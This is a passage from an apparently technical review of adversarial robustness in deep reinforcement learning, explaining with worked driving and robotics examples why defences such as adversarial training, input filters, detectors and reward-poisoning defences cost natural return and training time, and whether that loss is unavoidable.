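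*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the loss of performance comes from restricting the policy in many directions at once, including directions the agent seldom travels, rather than from smoothness itself. Its method, CATS, penalises abrupt changes in action from one step to the next instead of differences in action between similar states. Nearby states often lead to the same next states, so this indirectly makes their actions similar too. CATS was about as insensitive to noisy observations as several methods that penalise differences between similar states directly, except with SAC on LunarLander.

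But that test used random noise, so it provides little evidence about changes that an attacker aims at a weak point. Performance also fell when CATS was extended to enforce smoothness over a wider range of states.

### Planning for the worst case

Adversarial training against the strongest attacker, and methods that estimate worst-case return, can make an agent too cautious. If the penalty for a crash is 200 instead of 50, obeying the signal still earns 9 without an attack, but it earns −20 if an attacker swaps the signals. Always going earns 9 − 20 = −11. The best worst-case policy is now to wait at every signal, which earns 0 with or without an attack, so the defended car misses out on the 9 points it could have earned by obeying the signal when nobody attacks.

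How cautious an agent has to be depends on what the attacker can make it see. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that erases a pedestrian at a crossing from the camera image of an approaching car. The car should brake, but the altered image looks like an empty crossing, where it should drive on. To guard against this attack using the current image alone, a policy would have to brake at every empty crossing. An attack that only adds faint noise to the pixels doesn't require this, because the pedestrian remains visible.

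*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) tested adversarial training on three Atari games, with an attacker that could shift each pixel by 4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The training lowered return without an attack from 99.4 to 98.2 in Boxing (1%) and from 2,836 to 2,719 in Space Invaders (4%), but raised it by 5% in Carnival. Under Wang's own attack, the undefended agent scored 63 in Space Invaders and the defended one scored 2,558. Pixel changes this small rarely make one game position look like another that needs a different move, so the agent had little to gain from playing cautiously.

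That makes necessary caution a less convincing explanation for the losses of 32% to 72% that Li and colleagues measured on simulated robots. They suggest instead that the agents earn less because training against the strongest attacker gets stuck.

Training against the strongest attacker can trap an agent in a policy that withstands attacks but earns little. A car, for example, may learn to withstand attacks by driving slowly. A faster policy might withstand them just as well, but to reach it by small adjustments, the car may have to pass through policies that are fast and easy to attack. These intermediate policies score well without an attacker but terribly against the strongest one, so every small step towards higher speed lowers the car's score in training, and it stays slow. In one very small task, Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies ended in a low-return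 trap of this kind.

BARPO's results support this explanation. Its attacker chooses the observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, instead of the one that most reduces its return. This change raised natural return by 75% to 156% over training against the strongest attacker, even without the guidance from ordinary training that the full method adds. The lowest return under attack also rose, by 4% to 209%. If protection had made the original losses unavoidable, it should not have been possible to improve both.

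Wang's training attack also makes the changes that most alter the agent's action probabilities, which may be another reason his agents lost so little. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks, networks and training lengths all differed.

### What input filters remove

An input filter can lower natural return in two ways, and retraining can repair only one of them.

The first reason is a loss of information. If a filter turns two different observations into the same output, no policy acting on that output can respond to them differently. For example, if the roadside signal were covered, the car could do no better than always go and earn 4.

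The second reason is a mismatch between the filter and a policy trained without it. Suppose a filter passes on the signal from the previous stretch of road, where conditions are unrelated to those ahead. A car that still follows the signal goes 90% of the time, whether or not the road is clear, and earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, less than the 4 it would earn by ignoring the signal. Retraining the car with the filter in place would raise its return to 4 but could not recover the other 5 points.

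Real observations are usually related from one step to the next, so old ones keep some of their value, depending on how quickly the situation changes. At constant speed, the average of the last three positions equals the position one step ago. For a car that travels at 30 metres per second and receives ten observations a second, this is an error of 3 metres. The delay may hardly matter on an empty road, but it could be serious just before a collision. This may be why averaging made one of Mohan and colleagues' agents better at landing a spacecraft but made another much worse at highway driving.

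Rounding causes a different kind of error. With 16 levels spread evenly across an 8-metre road, neighbouring levels are 53 centimetres apart, so the reported position can be wrong by up to 27 centimetres. Near the boundary between two levels, a tiny movement makes the reading jump by 53 centimetres, and a policy trained on exact positions may steer sharply in response. A policy trained on rounded readings could learn to react less sharply, but it still could not detect a drift that stayed within one level.

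### The cost of false alarms

A detector leaves most observations unaltered, so the loss of natural return comes from the occasions when it reacts to a clean one.

Suppose a driving agent earns 1 point per step over an episode of 1,000 steps. The detector wrongly flags 1% of clean observations, and each alarm makes the car brake, which costs 5 points. The expected loss is

1,000 steps × 0.01 false alarms per step × 5 points = 50 points

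or 5% of the agent's natural return. The agent pays this in every episode, even if no attacker ever appears.

If attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms are false. Suppose an attacker alters one observation in 10,000, and the detector catches 90% of the altered observations but also flags 1% of the clean ones. Out of a million observations, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 altered ones and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is a response to an attack.

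The loss also depends on what the car does after an alarm. If it stops for good instead of braking briefly, it completes about 100 steps on average before the first false alarm and loses 90% of its return. To keep the chance of a false stop below 1% per episode, the detector could flag only about one clean observation in 100,000. A detector that flags so rarely will usually miss more attacks, and how many misses are acceptable depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do.

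A detector's design determines which genuine events set off false alarms. One type uses an autoencoder trained on clean observations and raises an alarm when the autoencoder reconstructs a new observation poorly. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* uses this reconstruction error to measure how realistic an image is. But an autoencoder may also reconstruct a genuine scene poorly, such as an overturned lorry, if its training data contained few similar scenes.

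Another type of defence, which Wang attributes to Lin and colleagues, predicts the next frame from earlier frames and the agent's actions, then compares it with the frame that actually arrives. It can also suggest an action based on the predicted frame. If something unexpected but genuine happened, such as a child running into the road, the two frames would differ greatly, and the child would be missing from the predicted one.

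A false alarm may also cause more false alarms. Suppose a detector replaces a suspicious reading with the last accepted one and leaves rejected readings out of its statistics. If a car brakes hard and the detector rejects the new speed, the next reading will be even further from the accepted values, so the detector is likely to reject that too. The agent then keeps acting on an outdated speed. The simple calculation above treats each alarm as a separate event with a fixed loss, so it would greatly underestimate the loss from a run of false alarms like this.

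### Which losses belong to which defences

| Family of defence | Main reason for lower natural return | What can reduce the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness penalties | Similar observations get the same action even when they need different ones | A smaller penalty, or one limited to states the agent visits |
| Adversarial training and worst-case estimates | The agent prepares for attacks that do not come, or training stops at a poor policy | A narrower threat model, or a weaker attacker during training |
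| Input filters | The filter removes or delays information, or produces inputs unfamiliar to the policy | Retraining with the filter, which repairs only the mismatch |
| Detectors | The agent reacts to clean observations as if they were attacks | A stricter threshold or a milder response to alarms |

Several defences combine these methods and can therefore lose return in more than one way. DP-DQN, for example, puts a diffusion model, a network that reconstructs clean images from noisy ones, in front of a policy that already plans pessimistically. The policy acts on an inaccurate image when the reconstruction is wrong, and may be more cautious than it needs to be even when the reconstruction is right.

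Defences against poisoning have a similar problem with rewards. A filter that discarded every reward below −20 as suspicious would stop an attacker from faking crashes. It would also discard every real crash from the training data, so the car might never learn that going on "blocked" earns −50.

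## Why does a defence make training slower and more expensive?

A defence can require more interaction with the environment or more computation per update. Extra interaction is the bigger problem outside a simulator. A physical robot that takes 20 steps a second needs about 28 hours for 2 million steps, and a faster computer will not shorten that. Smoothness penalties mostly add computation, because they reuse observations that ordinary training already collects. An attacker that learns alongside the agent also needs its own experience.

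### Training against a learned attacker

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* introduced ATLA, or alternating training with learned adversaries. The method trains two neural networks, in the original experiments with PPO. One is the agent's policy. The other is the attacker, which receives the true state and outputs a change to each number in the observation. A clipping step keeps every change within ε. Both networks start untrained, and each round has four steps:

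1. The program freezes the attacker. The agent acts for a batch of steps, sees only altered observations and collects its usual rewards.
2. PPO updates the agent from that batch.
3. The program freezes the agent. The attacker acts against it for a fresh batch and earns the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
4. PPO updates the attacker from the second batch.

When the attacker and the agent train on equal batches, half of all environment steps go to the attacker, so giving the agent as much experience as in ordinary training takes twice as many steps. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, also say that training an attacker doubles both the samples and the computing needed. They add that the attacker's task may be harder to learn than the agent's, especially in games played from pixels. With frames like those in Huang and colleagues' Atari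 experiments, the attacker must choose 28,224 changes at each step, while the agent chooses one of a few moves.

The agent may also need more training steps. In the original ATLA experiments, plain PPO trained for 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, while ATLA trained for 5 million. Both methods trained for 10 million steps on Ant. It is unclear from the published settings whether ATLA's totals include the attacker's steps. On the first three tasks, ATLA took 2.5 times as many steps as plain PPO if they are included, and five times as many if they are not. At those ratios, training the robot above would take 69 or 139 hours instead of 28.

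When comparing defences, Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps, less than half the number ATLA originally used on the same three tasks. The shorter training may partly explain why their ATLA agents did so badly under attack.

Each side also has to learn against an opponent that keeps changing. In the roadside signal example, suppose the car and the attacker take turns, each finding its best response before the other moves. The car starts by obeying the signal and earns 9. The attacker learns to swap the signals, and the car's return falls to −5. The car then learns to do the opposite of what the signal shows, and earns 9 again. The attacker responds by leaving the signals alone, so the car waits on clear roads, drives into blocked ones, and its return falls back to −5. It relearns to obey, and the cycle repeats. The car never settles on always going, the policy that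 earns 4 whatever the attacker does.

ATLA updates each side only once per round, so neither can get far ahead of the other. This reduces the risk of cycling but does not rule it out. In the original experiments, training converged on all four tasks, though it typically took more steps than ordinary training.

The same experiments include snapshots from the training of agents that combined ATLA with a smoothness penalty and a network with memory. "Attacked" is the average return under one strong attack.

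| Share of training completed | Hopper natural | Hopper attacked | Walker2d natural | Walker2d attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3,440 | 716 | 989 | 882 |
| 40% | 1,161 | 631 | 3,506 | 1,744 |
| 60% | 3,013 | 1,089 | 2,203 | 739 |
| 80% | 3,569 | 3,181 | 3,803 | 2,550 |
| 100% | 3,291 | 2,244 | 3,842 | 3,239 |

After a fifth of its training, the Hopper agent already earned as much without an attack as it did at the end, but its return under attack took much longer to rise. A designer who tracked only the return without an attack might have stopped training then and kept a fragile agent. A changing opponent might have caused the large swings during training, but ordinary PPO training is also erratic, and the table follows only one agent per task.

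A changing opponent also makes old experience less useful, because a batch from an earlier round contains observations that the current attacker would not produce. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* notes that earlier alternating methods worked only with algorithms that learn from fresh experience, such as PPO. They could not save steps the way SAC does, by reusing old experience.

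When an attacker alters observations, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, which is harder than an ordinary one even if the attacker is frozen. The altered observation no longer identifies the true state, so the agent may need to remember what it saw and did earlier. RARL's opponent pushes on the simulated body instead of altering observations, so freezing it leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. ATLA gives some of its agents a memory with an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step. Each update then passes errors back through as many as 100 steps, which adds computation.

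Tuning multiplies the extra computation because the attacker has its own learning rates and exploration setting. Results also vary so much between runs that the ATLA experiments trained 21 agents for each configuration and reported the one with median robustness. At 5 million steps each, that is 105 million steps per configuration. Testing one finished agent then meant training another 100 to 200 attackers against it. Measuring an undefended agent's worst-case performance requires the same test, but a designer who makes no claim about robustness can skip it.

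### Attacks too strong to learn from

A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing the returns of different actions. If the attacker makes every action fail, the returns are equally bad and the algorithm can't tell which action is better. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) describes this as losing the feedback signal. An agent may also get stuck in a poor region of the environment.

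Some attacks make the task impossible even for an agent with unlimited training. Schott and colleagues compare an open field with a narrow bridge. In the field, an attacker can corrupt nearly everything the agent sees and do little harm, because many positions lead to similar futures. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing virtually impossible. If another route is only slightly worse, the agent should learn to take it. If the bridge is the only way, training works only when attacks during the crossing are weak enough to leave some chance of recovery.

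The same attack can harm learning more when it comes early in training. Suppose an agent must cross a bridge in ten steps, any wrong step ends the attempt, and an untrained agent steps correctly half the time. It crosses about once in 1,024 attempts (0.5¹⁰). If an attacker spoils 20% of the steps that would have been correct, the chance of each correct step drops to 0.4, and the agent crosses about once in 9,500 attempts. Under the same attack, a trained agent that would otherwise step correctly 99% of the time still crosses about once in ten attempts, which is often enough to learn from.

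ATLA reduces the problem because its attacker also starts untrained, so the first perturbations are close to random. A fixed attack that uses its full budget from the first episode doesn't give the agent this easier start. But the agent learns little about robustness from attacks that are too weak, so some newer methods, including the one from Schott and colleagues, adjust the attacker's strength during training.

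### Computing bounds at every update

Some defences replace the learned attacker with bound propagation. This method calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could produce across all the observations the attacker could show. The values at the last layer give limits on the agent's action. Bound propagation takes no extra environment steps.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the method. The true reading is 1 and ε is 0.1, so the input lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The first unit computes 2x − 1, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The second computes 1.5 − x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The output adds the first unit to twice the second, so the calculated limits are

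0.8 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.6 and 1.2 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.4

The real output is always 2, because (2x − 1) + 2(1.5 − x) = 2. The limits are correct but loose because the calculation assumes both units can reach their lowest values together, which no single input can cause. This looseness can grow with each layer of a deep network, and an agent that trains against loose limits prepares for actions that no attacker could cause.

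This simple version carries two numbers per unit instead of one, so it takes roughly twice the arithmetic of running the network. Tighter methods also track how the units depend on one another, which takes more arithmetic. Liang and colleagues put the computation for efficient methods at a constant multiple of that needed to run the policy. But the program has to do this computation for every observation in every batch, and if the designer penalises wide limits, it must also work out how each weight in the network affects them.

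WocaR-RL adds a second value network that estimates worst-case return. For continuous actions such as joint torques, it also searches for the worst action within the limits, and 50 small search steps were enough in MuJoCo. In the WocaR-RL paper's Walker test, the method still needed only about half the training samples and half the running time of PA-ATLA, which trains an attacker. The comparison does not show that WocaR-RL needs as few samples or as little time as ordinary training.

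### Sample complexity under uncertain dynamics

An attacker who alters observations can give a driving agent a false speed reading, but the road itself stays the same. With uncertain dynamics, the agent sees the road correctly, but the road may behave differently than it did in training, for example because of black ice. Theorists have worked out fairly exactly how many samples robustness to uncertain dynamics requires.

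They usually describe the problem with a robust Markov decision process. For each state and action, the designer starts from the transition probabilities in the training environment, P₀, and allows any others within a distance σ. The value of an action then assumes the worst of these:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × min over permitted P of expected V(s′)

The agent still sees the true state, so at least one policy is best in every state. This is not the case in the signal example, where the attacker controls the observations.

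Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many samples an agent needs to learn a policy whose worst-case value is within τ of the best possible. They assume a finite task with S states and A actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action on request. Write H for 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, ordinary learning needs

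S × A × H³ ÷ τ²

samples. For robust learning, the answer depends on how the designer measures distance. With total variation, the measure from the smoothness bound, the requirement is

S × A × H² × min(H, 1/σ) ÷ τ²

Shi and colleagues prove that this many samples are enough and that, over almost the whole range of σ, no method can succeed with substantially fewer in the hardest cases. The number needed is never higher than for ordinary learning, and it is lower once σ exceeds about 1/H.

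The other measure is the chi-squared divergence, which adds up (P(s′) − P₀(s′))² ÷ P₀(s′) over the possible next states. Here they prove that

S × A × H⁴ × (1 + σ) ÷ τ²

samples are enough. When σ is close to 1, they also prove that about this many are necessary.

| Learning task, with γ = 0.99 (H = 100) | Samples compared with ordinary learning |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 |
| Robust, total variation, σ = 0.1 | about one tenth |
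| Robust, chi-squared, σ = 1 | about 100 times |

The two robust rows can represent a similar level of danger. If a car skids with probability 1% in training, total variation with σ = 0.1 and chi-squared with σ = 1 both allow that probability to rise to about 11%.

Total variation and chi-squared treat rare events differently. Under total variation, the probability of the worst outcome can rise by 10 percentage points, however rare that outcome was in training. Since there could then be a 10% chance of disaster at every step from any state, only about the next ten steps matter much. States therefore differ less in value, and the agent needs fewer samples. Under chi-squared, the probability of a skid can rise from 0.01% to about 1%, but a skid that never happens in training stays impossible. The worst case therefore depends on the exact probability of each rare event, which takes many samples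 to estimate.

For larger chi-squared sets, there is a wide gap between the number of samples proven necessary and the number proven sufficient. At σ = 10 and H = 100, again ignoring constants, the proven minimum is less than a tenth of the ordinary requirement, while the number that Shi and colleagues prove sufficient is about 1,100 times that requirement.

A robust policy may still have a lower natural return. The bounds count the samples needed to find the best worst-case policy, which may be very cautious. They also apply to tables of states, not neural networks, and assume that the simulator can start from any state. If the agent has to learn from a fixed set of records, S × A is replaced by 1 divided by the share of records that covers the rarest state-action pair. A manoeuvre that makes up one record in a million can then largely determine how many records are needed.

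### How hard it is to compute the best defence

The designer also has to turn the samples into a policy. For uncertain dynamics, this is fairly easy. The program applies the equation for Q repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the remaining error by γ. With γ = 0.99 and values up to 100, about 460 passes bring the error below 1.

Attacks on observations are much harder to plan against. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even a defence within a fixed margin of the best one is NP-hard, and that this remains true when both sides use policies without memory. Even when the attack is known and fixed, planning against it means solving a partially observable process. Allowing memory makes the search space enormous, because with ten possible observations an agent can see 10²⁰ different sequences in 20 steps.

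Computing the best attack is much easier than computing a defence. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the time required grows only polynomially with the size of the task, provided that rewards take finitely many values or the attacker does not change them.

If the attacker cannot touch observations and the agent sees the full state, the defender's problem becomes manageable too. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, McMahan and colleagues work backwards from the end. For each action the agent might send at the last step, their algorithm finds the replacement the attacker would choose, then keeps the action with the best result. It then does the same for the step before, using the values just computed. This works because the agent knows the true state and the attacker's reply to each action is predictable.

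In a test on a 10 by 10 grid with lava, an attacker could act only in two unmonitored areas. The undefended agent earned a reward of 3 without an attack, −100 when the attacker altered its observations and −160 when the attacker replaced its actions. The defended agent took a path between the two areas and still earned 3 under the strongest attack.

NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, so a particular task may still be easy. In a small grid world, the ATLA paper used a solver for partially observable processes to find a policy with memory that almost cancelled the effect of one fixed attacker. Such solvers cannot handle tasks as large as those in deep reinforcement learning, so ATLA trains a neural network instead, with no guarantee that the resulting policy is near the best defence.

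### Learning from poisoned rewards

Poisoning creates a different burden, because more data from the same source may be just as false. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies an attacker who wants the agent to adopt a particular target policy. The attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes, that lets the target policy beat every other policy by a margin m. The agent knows how the environment moves from state to state but sees only the poisoned rewards.

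An attack that changes rewards as little as possible leaves a trace. Suppose a delivery car can take route A, which actually earns 5 per trip, or route B, which earns 3, and an attacker wants B to look better by 0.1. The smallest change that does this lowers A's reward to 3.95 and raises B's to 4.05. An undefended car then takes B and earns 3.

A defender who knows the margin notices that B wins by exactly 0.1. The true rewards could be 3.95 + x for A and 4.05 − x for B, where x is any number from 0 upwards. If the car takes A with probability p, its true average is

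4.05 − 0.1p + x(2p − 1)

When p is below one half, the attacker can make this arbitrarily bad with a large enough x. Tossing a coin to choose the route gives the best worst case, earning 4 whatever x is. The car then loses 1 instead of 2 compared with the best route.

For larger tasks, Banihashem and colleagues find the policy with a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. They prove that the policy's score, which is its return multiplied by (1 − γ), is at least as high under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. The agent can therefore calculate a lower bound on its real performance from the poisoned rewards alone.

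The guarantee depends on guessing the margin, m, on which the designer in practice sets an upper limit. If the limit is too low, the agent treats the poisoned rewards as genuine and adopts the target policy. If it is high and nobody has attacked, the agent may hedge unnecessarily. In the example, genuine rewards of 3.95 and 4.05 would lead it to choose between the two options at random and lose an average of 0.05 per trip. Random noise added after the attack also obscures the exact ties that the defence looks for, and it lowered the defence's score in tests. An attacker who changes the rewards by more than the minimum needed can avoid leaving those ties.

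Banihashem and colleagues distinguish their setting from research on attackers who can corrupt a limited number of episodes in any way they like. Some loss is unavoidable against such an attacker. For example, suppose the car already knows that route B gives a reward of 1 on half of all trips. Route A gives a reward of 1 on either 60% or 40% of trips, and the car has a large set of records to find out which. An attacker who can alter 10% of the records can make either version of A look like 50%, so the car cannot tell which route is better.

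The records are then the same in both cases, so the car has to behave the same way in both. Always taking A loses 0.1 per trip if the true rate is 40%, and always taking B loses 0.1 if it is 60%. Tossing a coin loses 0.05 either way, and no rule can do better in both cases. If the attacker controls a share c of the records, the unavoidable loss in this example is c/2 per trip. Collecting more records reduces sampling error but not this loss.

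A similar limit applies when the car learns as it drives. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 on every trip and the other gives 0, but the attacker reports 0 for both over the first C trips. The car can't learn from those trips which route is better, so whatever rule it follows, it loses at least C/2 on average for one of the two ways the rewards could be assigned to the routes. Over T trips, the loss per trip is at least C/(2T), or half the share of trips that were corrupted.

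## Is the loss of performance unavoidable?

In the signal example, a car immune to swapped signals has to give up 5 of its 9 points, however well it is trained. On the simulated robots, BARPO recovered much of the return that plainer adversarial training had lost, so some of that loss was avoidable. Researchers disagree about which situation is typical, a dispute that began in image classification.

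### The case that the loss is inherent

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a classification task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a class label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature matches the label with probability p, and each weak feature is random noise plus a small multiple of the label.

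Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 or −0.03 depending on the class, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their average is then 0.03 or −0.03, give or take 0.01, so its sign gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03 or the reverse, which makes the sign wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift doesn't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always close to 1 or −1.

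Every classifier faces this conflict. An altered +1 example looks just like an unaltered −1 example whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier that gets the rare unaltered examples right must therefore get the common altered ones wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier is wrong on a share δ of unaltered examples, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ × p ÷ (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack is at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

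In the same year, Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = natural error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that a permitted change would push across its decision boundary. The paper that introduced the TRADES training method gives an example in which points lie on a line and the class alternates every ε, the largest permitted change. A classifier that is always right without an attack is always wrong under attack, while one that gives every point the same class is right half the time in both conditions. TRADES minimises natural error plus a weighted penalty on answers that a permitted change can alter. SA-PPO's smoothness penalty has much the same form.

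Both examples rely on an attacker who can make one class look like another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that images from different classes in several standard data sets are further apart than twice the usual ε. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists for those images, even if current training methods do not find it.

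Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm for adapting to an attacker during use can guarantee a small average regret in every task within a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. Regret is the return an agent loses compared with the best single policy in hindsight. The result holds even if the attacker has only one false observation available for each state. But the proof relies on an attacker who can make the agent confuse states with very different rewards and transitions, and Liu and colleagues note that the result may not apply where nearby states behave similarly.

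### The case that training methods cause it

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start from the consistency assumption that a permitted perturbation never changes which action is best, meaning that every observation ŝ in the perturbation set B(s) has the same best action as s.

Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy π\* is also the most robust. For any other policy π,

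worst-case value of π ≤ natural value of π ≤ natural value of π\* = worst-case value of π\*

The first inequality holds because the attacker can always choose to do nothing. The second holds because π\* is the best policy when there is no attacker. The final equality holds because π\* takes the same action whichever permitted observation it receives.

Ordinary agents are still fragile because training only approximates π\*, and it keeps errors small on average but not for every observation. Suppose going is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, whatever the agent observes. A network might estimate both values exactly for 99% of observations but underestimate the value of going by 2 for the other 1%. Its average error for going is only 0.02, yet it picks the wrong action for that 1%, and an attacker will look for those observations. If every error were below 0.5, half the gap between the two values,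 the attacker could not change the agent's choice.

Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore tries to reduce the largest error. For each recorded step, it searches for the permitted observation where the Q-value is most wrong and trains on that error. It also weights the worst steps in each batch more heavily. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that CAR-DQN performed at or near the top on standard benchmarks, including Atari games. Their 2025 follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, extends the approach to methods that learn a policy directly and concludes that robustness need not reduce natural return.

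### Where the consistency assumption fails

The signal example violates the assumption, because the best action depends on which signal the agent sees, and the attacker can show it either one. No training method can produce a policy that avoids this conflict.

The loss of performance would disappear if the attacker were weaker. Suppose the signal is a light with a brightness of 0.9 for "clear" and 0.1 for "blocked", and the attacker can change the brightness by up to 0.3. A "clear" light then always reads at least 0.6 and a "blocked" light at most 0.4, so a car that goes whenever the reading is above 0.5 earns a reward of 9 with or without an attack. Defence and performance conflict only if the attacker can change the brightness by at least 0.4, because both lights can then read 0.5. A car trained only on readings of 0.1 and 0.9 might still fail at 0.6, but better training could fix that.

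The assumption also fails wherever the best action switches gradually, such as at the distance where a car should start to brake. Mistakes there may be cheap, because the two actions are almost equally good near the switching point. Suppose one action's advantage over another changes by at most L points for each metre of distance. If the attacker can shift the reading by ε metres, the action that looks best is at most Lε points worse than the one that is best. Adding up the discounted losses gives

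natural return of π\* − worst-case return of π\* ≤ L × ε ÷ (1 − γ)

With L = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the ordinary optimal policy loses at most 5 points under any permitted attack, out of a possible 100 if each step's reward is between 0 and 1. The bound becomes useless when a small change in the observation hides a large change in the situation, as when an attacker erases a pedestrian from a camera image.

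### Weighting natural against worst-case return

Liang and colleagues designed WocaR-RL to let a designer choose how much natural return to give up. It learns a worst-case Q-function from the experience that ordinary training collects:

Q_worst(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected value of [min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)]

Here A(s′) is the set of actions that a permitted attack could make the policy take in the next state. Bound propagation may overestimate this set, so the exact solution can be too low but never too high. WocaR-RL then trains the policy to increase

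ordinary objective + κ × Q_worst − smoothness penalty

The smoothness penalty counts more in states where the best action is much better than the worst, such as when the ball is close to the agent's paddle in Pong.

The weight κ controls the trade-off. For the car that always goes on "clear" and goes with probability y on "blocked", leaving out the smoothness penalty, the objective is

(9 − 5y) + κ × (9y − 5) = 9 − 5κ + (9κ − 5)y

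The car obeys the signal when κ is below 5/9 and ignores it above 5/9, with nothing in between because this trade-off is a straight line. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, Liang and colleagues trained WocaR-RL agents with 40 values of κ and found that natural return fell as the return under attack rose. These results show what WocaR-RL can achieve, but a better algorithm might improve both returns.

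Liang and colleagues also tested undefended agents, so their results can be used to measure the loss of performance. The first four tasks below use PPO, and the last four are Atari games played with DQN. "Attacked" is the lowest average return under any of the attacks they tried. The attack budget for the Atari games is 3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Task | Undefended natural | WocaR natural | Undefended attacked | WocaR attacked |
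| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 6,032 | −660 | 4,269 |
| Hopper | 3,167 | 3,616 | 160 | 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 4,156 | 804 | 2,722 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,596 | −2,580 | 3,164 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 1,220 | 0 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | 45,527 | 44,156 | 0 | 8,239 |

Natural return fell on six of the eight tasks, by 2% to 15%, far less than Li and colleagues measured for plain adversarial training. The smaller differences may be due to chance, because each figure comes from one agent with middling performance, chosen from 30. The comparison with PPO may also be unequal, because Liang and colleagues say in one place that the undefended agent's network has no memory and in another that it has the same memory design as WocaR's.

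WocaR-RL needs extra computation to calculate the bounds and search for the worst action, which took 18% of training time on the robots. Training on Hopper took 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for SA-PPO and more than 5 for methods that train an attacker, but Liang and colleagues give no time for an undefended agent. The method also covers only attacks within a fixed budget. Liang and colleagues leave patch attacks, which can drastically change a small area of an image, for future work. Andam and colleagues measured a far lower return under attack for WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah, so the table may overstate its protection.

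When an agent is trained for both natural and worst-case return, a change to the network that improves one can reduce the other. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for attacks that add a bounded error to the agent's actions. Its method computes the direction of change that most improves each goal. If the two directions conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other, then takes a weighted average of the results.

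The same step would help a half-trained car in the signal example. Let x be the probability that the car goes on "clear" and y the probability that it goes on "blocked". Its natural return is 9x − 5y, and its return under attack, when the signals are swapped, is 9y − 5x. At x = y = 0.5, both returns are 2. With 80% of the weight on natural return, a simple weighted average changes x and y in the ratio 6.2 to −2.2, which lowers the return under attack. After the correction, the ratio is 4.3 to 3.1, and both returns rise.

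Once x reaches 1, only y can still increase, and each increase in y raises the return under attack but lowers natural return. The correction can help an agent reach x = 1, but it cannot remove this trade-off. Nie and colleagues say their method improves robustness while maintaining natural performance. Their method assumes that the agent always sees the true state, so it does not apply to false observations.

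### Choosing a policy during use

A single policy has to be either cautious or trusting before anyone knows whether an attacker will appear. The agent from Liu and colleagues avoids this choice by switching between several policies. It gives each policy a weight and then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and uses it for one episode.
2. It divides the episode's return by the probability of having picked that policy, which compensates for policies it rarely tries.
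3. It adds the result to that policy's running total and gives exponentially more weight to policies with higher totals.

Suppose the car has one policy that obeys the signal and another that ignores it, and an attacker swaps the signals on a share q of trips. Obeying earns an average of 9 − 14q and ignoring earns 4, so obeying is better as long as q is below about 36%. An agent that learns which policy is better can earn close to 9 when nobody attacks and close to 4 when every trip is attacked.

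Liu and colleagues build the set of policies during training. They start with one policy, then search for a new policy and an attacker against which it outperforms the best existing policy by as much as possible. They add the new policy to the set and repeat the search until new policies bring little improvement. Because the search chooses the attacker that maximises this improvement, rather than the one that causes the lowest return, the agent also prepares for weak attacks.

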